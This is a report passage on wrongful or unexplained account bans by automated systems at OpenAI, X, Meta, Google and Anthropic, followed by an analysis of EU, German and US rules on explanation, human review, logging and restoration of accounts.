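Researchers could use past cases to test how fuller records affect reviewers' decisions. They would collect bans for which the full evidence survives and ask independent experts to decide which were false. They would then assign each case at random to a reviewer who sees only the notice and the account's history, or to one who also sees the saved posts, rule version, score and threshold. The main results would be the share of false bans and the share of correct bans that each group overturned. The second share is essential because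 a reviewer who grants every appeal would overturn every false ban.

The test would need many false bans. If 2 per cent of bans are false, 1,000 cases contain about 20. If reviewers with a thin record caught 10 of their 20 and reviewers with a full record caught 14 of theirs, the difference could easily be chance. Researchers could add false bans from known incidents like the one under version 41, as long as they did not present the share of false bans in the resulting sample as the service's normal error rate.

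Testing prevention is harder because one faulty rule can affect thousands of accounts at once. If those accounts are all in the same group, a single incident could decide the result. Researchers would have to compare many rules or many teams. For example, they might give enforcement teams detailed logs in random order over a year, then record how long each team took to notice a faulty rule and how many accounts the rule had disabled by then. Every team would need the same independent check for errors, since better logs also reveal more old mistakes.

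A trial could also use existing research methods to ask users how fairly they felt the service had treated them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study of explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest the result, in which 267 people considered a fictional loan decision. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), participants saw a post, its outcome and a description of who had decided, then rated their satisfaction with how the decision-makers had handled it. With real bans, researchers should report the ratings separately for people who won and lost their appeals. Otherwise, one group of reviewers could seem fairer than another simply because it granted more appeals.

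## Cases of mistaken or unexplained bans

Until someone runs such a trial, most evidence about what goes wrong in real bans comes from individual cases, in which the user can publish the notice, the appeal and the refusal, but the company usually publishes a sentence or two, or nothing. A company may have a detailed record, including the post, the score and the rule version, and still tell the user only "spam", perhaps to avoid helping spammers or because nobody built a way to pass the details on. What its staff can do later is better evidence of what it recorded than the notice is. If they can find and reopen the accounts that a faulty filter disabled, the company must have stored something that links those accounts to the fault.

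### OpenAI's mass suspension of June 2026

On Friday, 5 June 2026, OpenAI reported that it had wrongly suspended some accounts, a fault that affected logins and its coding tool Codex. In its public status updates, OpenAI blamed "an issue" but did not say what the issue was or how many people it affected. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of those updates by a service that monitors outages, gives the time of each one:

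| Time (UTC) | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| 5 June, 13:26 | It is investigating problems with login and Codex |
| 14:20 | It has identified the problem and is working on a fix |
| 15:19 | It has wrongly suspended some accounts and is restoring them, along with subscriptions and credits |
| 16:09 | All services have recovered; OpenAI marks the incident as resolved |
| 19:09 | Users have their access back; work on subscriptions and credits continues |
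| 20:53 | Everyone affected should have received an email |
| 21:19 | Staff are finding more affected users |
| 6 June, 06:16 | Wrongly suspended users have their access back and have received an email; OpenAI again marks the incident as resolved |

A second monitoring service gives the same date in IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

OpenAI first declared the problem solved less than three hours after it began investigating, then spent another 14 hours on it. Much of the later work concerned subscriptions and credits. OpenAI emailed the people affected, so it could evidently identify their accounts. But 26 minutes after announcing that everyone should have received an email, it reported finding more users, and it has not explained how it missed them.

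The restoration may also have missed people whose appeals had already failed. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, Madbaron (2026) describes appealing immediately and receiving what looked like an automatic refusal. Later that day, a message told users to wait while OpenAI fixed everything. According to Madbaron, OpenAI then restored the accounts of people who had waited, but not of those who had appealed and lost. In an email Madbaron quotes, support said it could not "override or manually re-review" a final decision, and acknowledged that this was frustrating for anyone whose appeal came before the broader fix. If this account is right, appealing immediately left users worse off than waiting, which is why a service must be able to reopen a closed appeal.

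OpenAI's staff gave a different account in the same thread. One employee first wrote that the ban probably needed an individual review and asked for a support ticket. After seeing the case number, the employee wrote that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. This contradicted Madbaron's statement that no human had looked at the case, and neither side published evidence that would settle the matter.

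The dates also do not show whether the ban came from the same fault. Madbaron placed the mass ban "probably on Thursday" (4 June), which would fit the employee's version, but also remembered OpenAI's reassurance arriving on the same day as the ban, which fits Friday better. Even a ban on Thursday could have come from the same fault, because OpenAI announced its investigation at 13:26 on Friday and the first wrongful suspension may have happened earlier. The version of the software that disabled the account would be better evidence than the date, and OpenAI may well have recorded it.

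The employee also dated the mass suspension to 5 July, evidently a slip for 5 June, since the thread was already online on 16 June. The error does little harm in a forum reply, but if support staff used the wrong month to decide which bans belonged to the incident, they would turn away everyone it had affected.

Two other users described bans on 5 June that OpenAI did not reverse with the rest. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella reported receiving the ban email that day and an automated refusal after appealing. An employee suggested appealing again, but rvarella replied that the system would not allow it. The employee then wrote that the appropriate team had reviewed the account, that the outcome stood, and that OpenAI could not say more about the decision. The employee pointed to OpenAI's Privacy Portal, where people can request a copy of their data, as a possible way to retrieve the years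 of work stored in the account. The thread closed with no report of whether the request worked.

In *Account Suspension Appeal*, Kanon0917 gave the time of the ban as 17:53 UTC. If that is correct, OpenAI suspended the account almost two hours after first marking the incident as resolved. The fault may still have been active, or the ban may have been unrelated to it. An employee moved the case to a private support ticket, so the outcome is unknown.

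OpenAI presumably also banned people for real violations that day, and they could have read about the fault and blamed it for their bans. OpenAI therefore has good reason to recheck an account banned on 5 June, but the date alone does not prove the ban was a mistake.

### Appeals refused within minutes

Complaints continued after the June incident. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, another thread on the OpenAI forum, paying customers described losing their accounts around 25 June. Several said OpenAI had approved them for cybersecurity work, which automated systems can misclassify as hacking. An employee confirmed that a team was investigating the reported bans but gave no cause.

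One of these customers later received an email in which OpenAI admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and apologised. OpenAI restored the account on the free plan, although the customer had paid on 7 June and lost access on the 25th. The email does not confirm that the other bans in the thread were mistaken, though some people there reported two failed appeals.

*Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident* (Haruhi968, 2026) describes a support case that an AI agent closed as a duplicate within minutes, and a second appeal that OpenAI refused within seconds. A reply that fast is strong evidence that nobody read the appeal before answering it. It is weaker evidence that nobody ever reviewed the ban, because a person might have examined the account earlier. But an earlier review could not have considered what the user wrote in the appeal.

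Haruhi968 also quoted OpenAI's admission about incorrectly suspended accounts as though it concerned 25 June, but it comes from the 5 June status update. Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4932* (2026) shows that the problem OpenAI reported on 25 June involved wrongly cancelled subscriptions. Other users suspected that this billing problem had triggered their bans, which the 25 June update neither confirms nor rules out. People who receive no specific reason for a ban will look for one in whatever the company has published, and may then write an appeal about the wrong incident. An incident number in the ban notice would prevent this without revealing how the detection works.

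Another user, in the thread *Account Deactivated* (2026), lost access on 9 July and appealed the same day. The user reported that OpenAI called the ban an error and promised to restore access, but never did. Two days later, the user received a message upholding "a warning", although the account was still completely closed. An employee on the forum referred the user back to the appeal form.

The two messages could have come from separate systems, or a reviewer could have reversed the earlier decision and picked the wrong template. OpenAI's staff could check the decision record for a granted appeal and the execution history for an attempt to reopen the account.

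A company with a large following got a faster result from Anthropic. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American financial app, on 18 April 2026. The notice referred to "a high volume of signals" that violated the usage policy but did not identify the signals or the violation. Belo could appeal only through an online form. Its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X, and more than 15 hours after his post spread widely, he announced that Anthropic had restored the accounts.

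Molina called the suspension a false positive, and Anthropic apologised by email for the inconvenience after investigating the appeal. Molina credited the publicity for the reversal, but the ordinary appeal may have reached a reviewer at the same time. Only Anthropic could find out, by checking when the reviewer opened the case and who had requested the review.

### X's spam filter in March 2026

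X gave a more specific explanation for a wave of suspensions in March 2026. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for roughly 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99 per cent of those affected. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported his statement on 14 March, two days after it first covered the suspensions.

The suspended users had much less information. X accused them of "inauthentic behaviors" in its notices, while many said they had only liked posts, reposted or scrolled. X instantly refused some of their appeals. The suspensions trended on X in Japan, where people called them the "spring BAN wave", according to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026).

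X's internal records must have been better than its notices, because the company needed a list of the affected accounts, or at least an estimate of their number, to calculate that it had reinstated 99 per cent of them. Bier did not say in the statement whether X identified the accounts by the filter's version or by the time of each suspension, which is less reliable.

The percentage is hard to interpret without the total number of suspensions. If the filter suspended 10,000 accounts, 100 remained closed, but if it suspended a million, 10,000 did. X also did not explain why those accounts stayed closed. They may have broken another rule, as 300 of the accounts did in the version 41 example, or the program that reversed the suspensions may have failed on them.

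PiunikaWeb also found complaints from users whom X had told by email that their accounts were restored, although the accounts remained suspended. A program may have sent the email before reopening the account, or another rule may have suspended the account again straight afterwards. The user sees the same contradictory message in both cases, but the company needs to fix the order of its steps in the first and check the other rule in the second.

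*Got banned from Antigravity for using OpenCode*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum about its AI coding tool Antigravity, shows a similar gap between announcement and result. A notice in the thread promised a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts", but other posters wrote that they were still waiting after two days. Some had used outside software with their Google accounts, which may have broken the terms of service, so the reversal is not an admission that every ban was mistaken.

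The fault at X also made it difficult to learn which appeals work. For a later article, PiunikaWeb searched Reddit for people who had recovered their accounts and found several who had succeeded on their fifth appeal. It advised waiting 48 hours between attempts and writing politely, and said people had recovered their accounts after copying successful emails. But one user had sent 23 appeals without success.

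People who succeed on the fifth attempt are more likely to share their method than people who give up after the fourth. Timing could also make an appeal seem to have worked when it didn't. Someone who appeals every two days while engineers are reopening thousands of accounts will have sent an appeal shortly before regaining access. To test the advice, X would have to compare the accounts that a reviewer reopened with those that the mass reversal reopened. If a fifth identical appeal does succeed where four failed, X's reviews are inconsistent, and the people who won by persisting should have won on their first appeal.

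A review can also work as intended. Search Engine Journal quoted a user who received a spam notice during another sweep in July, requested a review and regained the account about 12 hours later. The user had recently called an app a scam and wondered whether that had triggered the notice. Even after a quick and successful appeal, a user may not know how to avoid another ban.

### Meta users accused of child exploitation

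Many Facebook and Instagram users say Meta accused them of child sexual exploitation without telling them what they had supposedly posted. CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations* describes several cases. Monica Montone, who runs a gym in Pennsylvania, lost the gym's pages. George Dixon, an IT analyst in New Jersey, worried that the police or the FBI would come to his door. Eric Cunningham, a teacher in Chicago, said Meta rejected his appeal within minutes and never told him what had triggered the ban.

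All three denied the accusation. Their denials are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them, and a statement such as "I never posted anything like that" could be true in several situations. Meta may have acted on a like, a group membership or a linked account. A hijacker may have posted the material, or a classifier may have misclassified a family photograph as abuse. An appeal would need different evidence in each case, and a user who knows only the name of the rule has to guess which evidence to provide.

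Meta has a good reason not to send the user an image that might show abuse, but it could still tell them the date, the type of item, whether they had posted it or only reacted to it, and whether it matched a known image or merely resembled one. Dixon could then have searched his activity for that day. He asked that a person check the AI's work before the company acts on such a serious accusation.

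Montone regained access with help from the CBS station in Philadelphia, which first reported on the problem that November. Dozens more people then contacted the station's reporters. After months of questions, a Meta spokesperson agreed to look into a list of accounts from the station but did not answer its specific questions about the allegations or the appeals. Meta could evidently look up individual cases when it chose to, but its findings are not public. It is therefore unclear whether Meta restored Montone's account because it had misread an image, because it had applied the wrong rule, or because it decided to give her another chance.

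Dixon and Cunningham both subscribed to Meta Verified, which promises direct customer support, but said they still got no help. They later complained to their states' attorneys general. A petition describing the bans as a systemic failure gathered nearly 60,000 signatures. According to CBS News, investigators testified in a civil trial against Meta that AI systems were overwhelming law enforcement with false reports. The testimony does not show that Meta reported any of these three users.

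The public comments to the Oversight Board contain many similar complaints. People wrote that Meta had disabled their accounts for child exploitation content they had never posted, or after a stranger had taken over the account. Others could not appeal or download their data. Some opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified but got no useful support. Meta disabled other commenters' new accounts because it forbids banned users to return.

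### Google and the medical photographs

An older case at Google shows more of what the company held, because the police investigated it. Kashmir Hill described it in the *New York Times* in August 2022, under the headline *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal*. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, noticed that his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to review before a video consultation. Mark's phone automatically backed up the photographs to his Google account.

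Two days later, Google disabled the account over "harmful content". Mark lost his email, contacts and pictures. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. The notice linked to a list of possible violations that included child sexual abuse. Mark guessed that the medical pictures had caused the ban and explained them in an appeal, but Google refused to restore the account and gave no further explanation.

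Mark did not know that Google's reviewers had also flagged an older family video. It showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, so his appeal answered only part of the case against him. Google had also reported him to the authorities. The San Francisco police obtained the contents of his account with a warrant, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. When the investigator tried to contact Mark, his old phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation only from a letter that arrived in December 2021.

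Mark appealed again with the police report, which found that no crime had occurred, and Google still refused to lift the ban. The pictures could have broken Google's rules without being criminal, and the company told Hill that it stood by its decision. But the police finding made it hard to argue that Mark had exploited his child, which was the accusation behind the ban.

In 2022 Google told Mark it was permanently deleting the account. The investigators Google had alerted about him still had a copy of its contents on a USB drive, which was his best chance of recovering his family photographs. When Hill's article appeared, he was trying to get a copy from the police. He had decided against suing Google because of the cost.

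### The Oversight Board's first account case

Mark could not appeal the ban to anyone outside Google. Meta has the Oversight Board, but until recently the Board could review only individual posts. On 4 June 2026, it published its first decision about a permanently disabled account, in a case Meta had referred to it.

The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts placed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, a third used a sexual slur against her, and two others attacked politicians and an unidentified couple. The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the bullseye posts were credible threats and that the ban was justified. It also upheld the removal of all five posts.

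This case therefore doesn't count as a false ban, but the decision shows how much Meta can record about an account. Meta told the Board that it had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and had given it numerous strikes over the previous year. It knew that the account was close to the threshold for being disabled automatically but had not crossed it. The account holder made no statement to the Board, so it is unclear how much of this history he had seen.

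Despite these records, Meta missed the threats at first. The journalist complained to employees she knew, who initially had only the slur removed. After another complaint, Meta found the bullseye posts and banned the account. The Board objected that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. It added that the delay was unfair to the account holder, since earlier penalties might have given him more opportunities to change his behaviour. Montone and Molina got their accounts back only after drawing attention outside the normal process. On the OpenAI forum, rvarella complained of not having "thousands of followers to make noise".

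The Board also found the rules hard to follow. One of Meta's pages listed a possible 30-day ban on creating content after five strikes, while another listed it after ten. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations. Before a permanent ban, it only stops them from broadcasting live, a feature reserved for users with more than 1,000 followers. A user who never broadcasts therefore faces almost no penalty before losing the account. The Board suggested a period in which the user could read but not post.

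After receiving more than 750 public comments, the Board set out principles for Meta and other social media companies. Several concern what users should be able to see:

- *Violation history.* Users should have a dashboard with the account's current status, its past violations, the available appeals and the progress of any appeal under way. They should be able to download this information.
- *Automation.* The company should explain what part automated systems played in reviewing the content or behaviour and in imposing the penalty. It should also disclose any role a government request played.
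- *Reasons after disablement.* A user who has lost the account should still be able to see the reasons and reach the appeal process. The notice should arrive when the penalty takes effect, in a language the user understands, and name the rule.

The Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing when they appeal, a point on which the European Commission has also challenged Meta. The Board observed that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the decision through the same automated process again. It called for prioritizing human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation can end an account.

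These principles would have helped many of the people in the other cases. Haruhi968 would have learned whether a person had been involved, and the customer OpenAI told about a "warning" could have checked the account's status. But the Board's list of what a notice must contain does not expressly include the post or image at issue. Cunningham still could not have answered a notice that gave only the rule and the use of automation, such as "child sexual exploitation, detected automatically." The principles also do not cover how a company should restore an account or compensate its owner after a successful appeal.

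The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. In January, Meta had promised on its page about the Oversight Board case to carry out the decision and post an update. The decision left the ban in place, so that promise does not commit Meta to any of the principles. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell credits Meta with an AI support assistant that can explain removed posts and track appeals. Meta launched the assistant before the decision, so it is not a response to the Board's advice.

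McConnell, a Board member, also writes that the Board still has no mandate to accept account cases. The people who submitted the 750 comments could describe their bans to the Board but not appeal them.

### Why complaints do not give an error rate

One confirmed case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. OpenAI's status updates show that a company can declare a mass suspension resolved while some users are still locked out. X's statement shows that a new filter can suspend legitimate accounts for half a day. Forum threads are weaker evidence, though an employee's reply can confirm parts of a user's report. A user's report alone is a good reason to investigate a possible failure, but it doesn't prove that the failure happened.

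Counting such cases does not show how often bans are mistaken. Suppose 500 people show convincingly that a service banned them by mistake in a given month. If the service disabled 10,000 accounts that month, at least 5 per cent of its bans were mistaken. If it disabled a million, the same 500 cases would show only that at least 0.05 per cent were. Signatures on the petition against Meta cannot be counted as confirmed mistakes, because people can sign it without having lost an account, and nobody has checked the bans of those who had.

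Complaints also leave out some mistaken bans and include some correct ones. An innocent person accused of child exploitation may be too ashamed to go public, while a spammer has reason to claim innocence, especially on a day the company has admitted a fault. These errors do not reliably cancel out. Only some of the people affected post on English-language forums or contact local television stations, and journalists tend to choose the most striking stories.

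To estimate the rate of false bans, independent reviewers would have to examine the original evidence for a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed. If they found 12 false bans among 1,000, the rate would be about 1.2 per cent, with some uncertainty because of the sample's size. They would also have to report the cases they could not judge because the evidence was gone. Overturn rates are easier to obtain, but they cover only the bans that people contested and depend on how well the company reviews appeals. A company that refuses every appeal will have an overturn rate of zero, even if many of its bans are false.

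## What laws and courts require

In most of these cases, the company decided how much to tell the user and whether a person would look at the appeal. Some laws restrict that freedom by requiring a company to log each action, explain it to the user, have a person review it, or restore the account after a mistake. Most laws that apply to bans require only some of these steps.

### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

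The European Union's Digital Services Act covers the widest range of services. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. If such a service suspends or terminates an account because of something the user posted, it must send a statement of reasons. According to the text of the Act published by the Council of the EU, the statement must include:

- the measure taken and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies;
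- the facts behind it, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the content or the service found it on its own initiative;
- whether automated means detected the content or played a part in the decision;
- the law or contract term that the content allegedly broke, and why;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

The user must receive the statement by the day the restriction begins. It must be as precise as reasonably possible, and specific enough for the user to appeal effectively. A notice containing only the word "spam" would probably fail this test. The service must disclose that it used automation, but the Act doesn't require it to disclose the model version, the score or the threshold.

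Under Article 17, a service does not have to send a statement if it has no contact details for the user, if it is carrying out an authority's order against illegal content, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which means bulk spam. Under version 41 of the link-spam rule, the network might have relied on the spam exemption and sent nothing to any of the 12,000 accounts. The exemption depends on what the posts were, not on how the classifier scored them, so the network would still have had to send the volunteer a statement about the flood warnings. But it would have had no reason to send one until somebody found the fault, which the statement would have helped to expose.

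The duty is also limited to bans for content that is illegal or breaks the service's terms, so it does not apply when an employer's security tool locks an account because of a suspected intruder.

Article 20, on complaints, applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread their users' information to the public. Platforms must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after learning of a decision. A platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay" if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds to conclude that the content was permitted, or shows that the user's conduct did not warrant the penalty.

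Software may not decide these complaints alone. The platform must have suitably qualified staff supervise the decisions, although the Act doesn't explicitly require a person to read every complaint. It also doesn't require a person to approve the original ban, so a platform can let software disable an account and involve staff only when the user complains.

None of these articles requires a platform to keep an audit log. The six-month period gives a platform a practical reason to keep the posts, but it could do so without recording the rule version or the account's prior state. The duty to reverse does not mention API keys, linked accounts or subscription time, and Article 20 provides no compensation for income lost during the ban.

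Micro and small enterprises are exempt from Article 20 unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. The EU generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Such a company must still give a statement of reasons if it hosts content, so users of a small forum can learn why it banned them but have no right under the Act to make it review the ban.

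The same exemption applies to Article 21, which lets users of larger platforms take a dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The service must be free or nearly free for the user. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. If the user wins, the platform must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The decision isn't binding, so the platform doesn't have to restore the account. The user can go to court at any stage.

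### Which parts of an AI assistant the Act covers

The Digital Services Act was written for search engines and for services that store or spread what their users supply. An AI assistant does some of this, but it also writes new text for one person to read in private. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only "some aspects" of the Claude.ai service fall within the Act, but does not list them. The report mentions actions against accounts and web addresses that an outside search provider blocks at Anthropic's direction. Anthropic adds that the EU's reporting templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

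A conversation that a user publishes through a link resembles a hosted web page, so the Act plausibly covers it. A private answer is different, because the model wrote it and nobody else can see it. Prompts and uploaded files are harder to classify, because the company stores them for the user, as a host would, but mainly to run the assistant.

If Anthropic bans a user over a published conversation, the user probably has a right to a statement of reasons, but that right is less certain if the ban is over a private prompt. The right to complain under Article 20 is narrower still, since it depends on the service spreading information to the public. Anthropic lets banned users appeal in any case, but where the Act doesn't apply, Anthropic could change that procedure without breaking Articles 17 or 20.

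### Enforcement against Meta and in Germany

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) gives the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Users could appeal, but they could not explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. According to heise's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, officials had received "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, and one official mentioned how hard it is to appeal when Meta blocks a Facebook page.

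On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made promises by Meta legally binding. Meta will add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. It has four months to do so, until the end of March 2027.

News reports differ on whether the case is over. *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, a report by the news agency DPA in TechCentral.ie, says the European Commission will close these proceedings after Meta has made the changes. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has already adopted two closing decisions. In Washington Hispanic's *Meta facilitará las denuncias de contenido ilegal*, a Meta spokesperson welcomed the Commission's decision to accept the promises and close its investigations, which fits that account.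 Either way, Meta seems to have avoided a fine on this point. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, which for Meta could have exceeded €12 billion.

The text box should help users who know what they are accused of. It would do less for someone like Eric Cunningham, who never learned what had triggered his ban. None of the promises in these news reports concerns the level of detail in Meta's reasons or the people who review appeals.

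National regulators handle other complaints. The annual report for 2025 from Germany's regulator, part of the Federal Network Agency, lists more than 2,000 complaints, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram: Meta's AI deletes accounts and appeals go nowhere*. The most common complaint was that a platform had restricted an account, content or a service without properly explaining why. The regulator has opened 26 proceedings, several of them about reasons or internal complaints. These allegations are unproven, but they suggest that many users still receive notices they cannot use, even though Article 17 has applied in full since February 2024.

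### Automated decisions and the Uber ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions about people even when no one has posted anything. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on the contract or the person's agreement, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 gives people the right to know whether a company has made such a decision about them and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

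The privacy organisation noyb (2021) relied on these rights in a complaint about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that had refused to register an applicant. In the complaint, noyb asked whether software had made the decision and by what logic. It also asked how long the company would keep the data, since that might determine when the applicant could try again. Noyb also had to ask which company had refused the registration.

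A company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by showing that a person took a real part in the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this defence on 4 April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not sufficiently explained their qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision. The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about the logic behind the deactivations.

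Uber's employees may have examined some cases carefully, but the company had to prove that to a court years later. A decision record could have helped by showing who opened the case, how long they spent on it, what evidence they saw and whether they had the power to reject the software's proposal. Data on how often reviewers rejected proposals would also help. If they had approved every one of 5,000 proposals in under ten seconds each, a court would have good reason to call their involvement symbolic.

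The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they follow its principles, but it doesn't require a log with these details. Under Article 22, a driver can insist that a person review the ban, but that person can uphold it.

### Termination of gig workers' accounts

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, closes the gap that Uber's defence relied on. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even if the worker is self-employed. Platforms must give the staff who oversee the automated systems the training and authority to override them, and may not dismiss or discipline staff for doing so.

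The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, along with a contact person who can discuss them. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a specific written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer adequate compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or switching it off. Few other rules address both the wrongly closed account and the faulty system behind it.

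A platform's deadline for correcting a wrongful decision can pass before its deadline for replying to a request for review. Suppose a platform deactivates a driver on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply. But it must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of adopting it, so the correction is due by 15 March, nine days before the reply. National laws could fix this by setting an earlier deadline for the reply.

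The exemption for "business users", as defined in a separate EU regulation from 2019, may matter more. These are roughly people who sell goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary, and they do not get the rights to an explanation, written reasons, review and correction. A platform might argue that its self-employed workers are business users. If that argument succeeded, the workers would still be entitled to have a person decide on their accounts, because that rule is in a different article, but they would need another legal basis for demanding reasons.

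The directive does not require platforms to keep an internal log of each decision either. It does require national courts to be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material, and to protect that material once they have it. This gives a platform an incentive to keep good records, since it will struggle to defend itself without them, but a court cannot make it disclose information that nobody recorded.

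Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) had listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive by the deadline.

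Most governments had not notified the Commission of any measures, a spokesperson said, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The Commission can send a late government a formal warning and then take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines, though none of this money goes to workers. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a different directive, on whistleblowers. Until their countries act, drivers in most of the EU will have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

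### Logging under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging duty of these EU laws, covering AI systems used for purposes that the Act lists as high-risk. Developers must build these systems to record events automatically, and both the developer and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A person must also be able to oversee the system. People seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

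The list includes systems that decide whether to terminate work-related contracts or that monitor how people behave at work, so it can cover software that deactivates drivers. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list. The same classifier could therefore be high-risk when a delivery company uses it to dismiss couriers but not when a social network uses it to ban users. A moderation system might still be high-risk for another reason, such as trying to recognise people's emotions from their faces. Software that only carries out rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act, even if it closes thousands of accounts.

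These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as worker management. They apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

A log that satisfies the Act may still not be enough to reverse a ban. The Act requires logs mainly so that people can identify risks and monitor how a system is working. It does not list the fields each log entry needs for worker-management systems, so a courier company could record every output of its software without recording which settings a deactivation had changed.

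### The United States and Seattle's ordinance

No general federal law in the United States requires a private service to log its reasons for a ban, explain them, review the ban or restore the account. The constitutional guarantee behind Citron's argument binds only governments. Section 230, a federal statute, also protects online services from many lawsuits over their decisions about users' content, and courts have applied it to account closures. A user can still sue for breach of contract, but the terms of service often let the company close an account at its discretion.

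Federal law requires companies in some industries to give reasons for their decisions. A lender that closes one customer's credit account must usually give the specific reasons or tell the customer how to get them. A company that takes action against someone because of a background report generally has to tell that person which firm supplied the report. Neither rule applies when a social network bans someone for spam.

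Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that require large social platforms to explain certain moderation decisions to affected users. Trade associations for the platforms challenged both laws as violations of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the duty to explain is constitutional.

A Seattle ordinance that took effect in January 2025 goes much further for gig workers. Delivery companies and other covered apps must normally give a worker 14 days' notice of a deactivation, except after egregious misconduct, and must have a person review each one. They must also give the worker the records they relied on, including the date, time and place of each incident and a copy of the evidence, and keep their records for three years. If the worker challenges the deactivation, the company must substantiate it or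 reinstate the worker, normally within 14 days.

An employee with the authority to reinstate the worker must certify the records. This addresses a problem in many of the forum cases, where the person answering the user could not change the result. But a city ordinance has limited reach, so a courier in Houston who works for the same app under the same software has none of these rights.

### The four duties compared

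| Rule | Internal log | Explanation to the user | Human review | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | No | Yes, with some exemptions | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | No | Yes, a reasoned answer to the complaint | Yes, staff supervise the answer | Yes, if the complaint succeeds |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | No | Yes, the outside body's decision | Yes, outside the company | Not binding |
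| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | No specific log | Yes, about the logic of decisions by software alone | Usually, on request | No |
| Platform Work Directive | No specific log | Yes, in writing | Yes, for the decision itself; a further review on request | Yes, or compensation |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, on request | Oversight of the system | No |
| Seattle's ordinance | Yes, records kept for three years | Yes, with the evidence | Yes | Yes, if the company cannot substantiate the deactivation |

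Only Seattle's ordinance requires all four. Several laws can apply to one ban. From December 2027, an Italian courier whose account an AI system helped close should be able to combine the written reasons and correction required by the directive with the logs required by the AI Act. A social media user in Italy gets an explanation and a complaint procedure, but no law in the table requires the platform to keep the detailed record needed to support the complaint.

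### Whether detailed reasons help offenders

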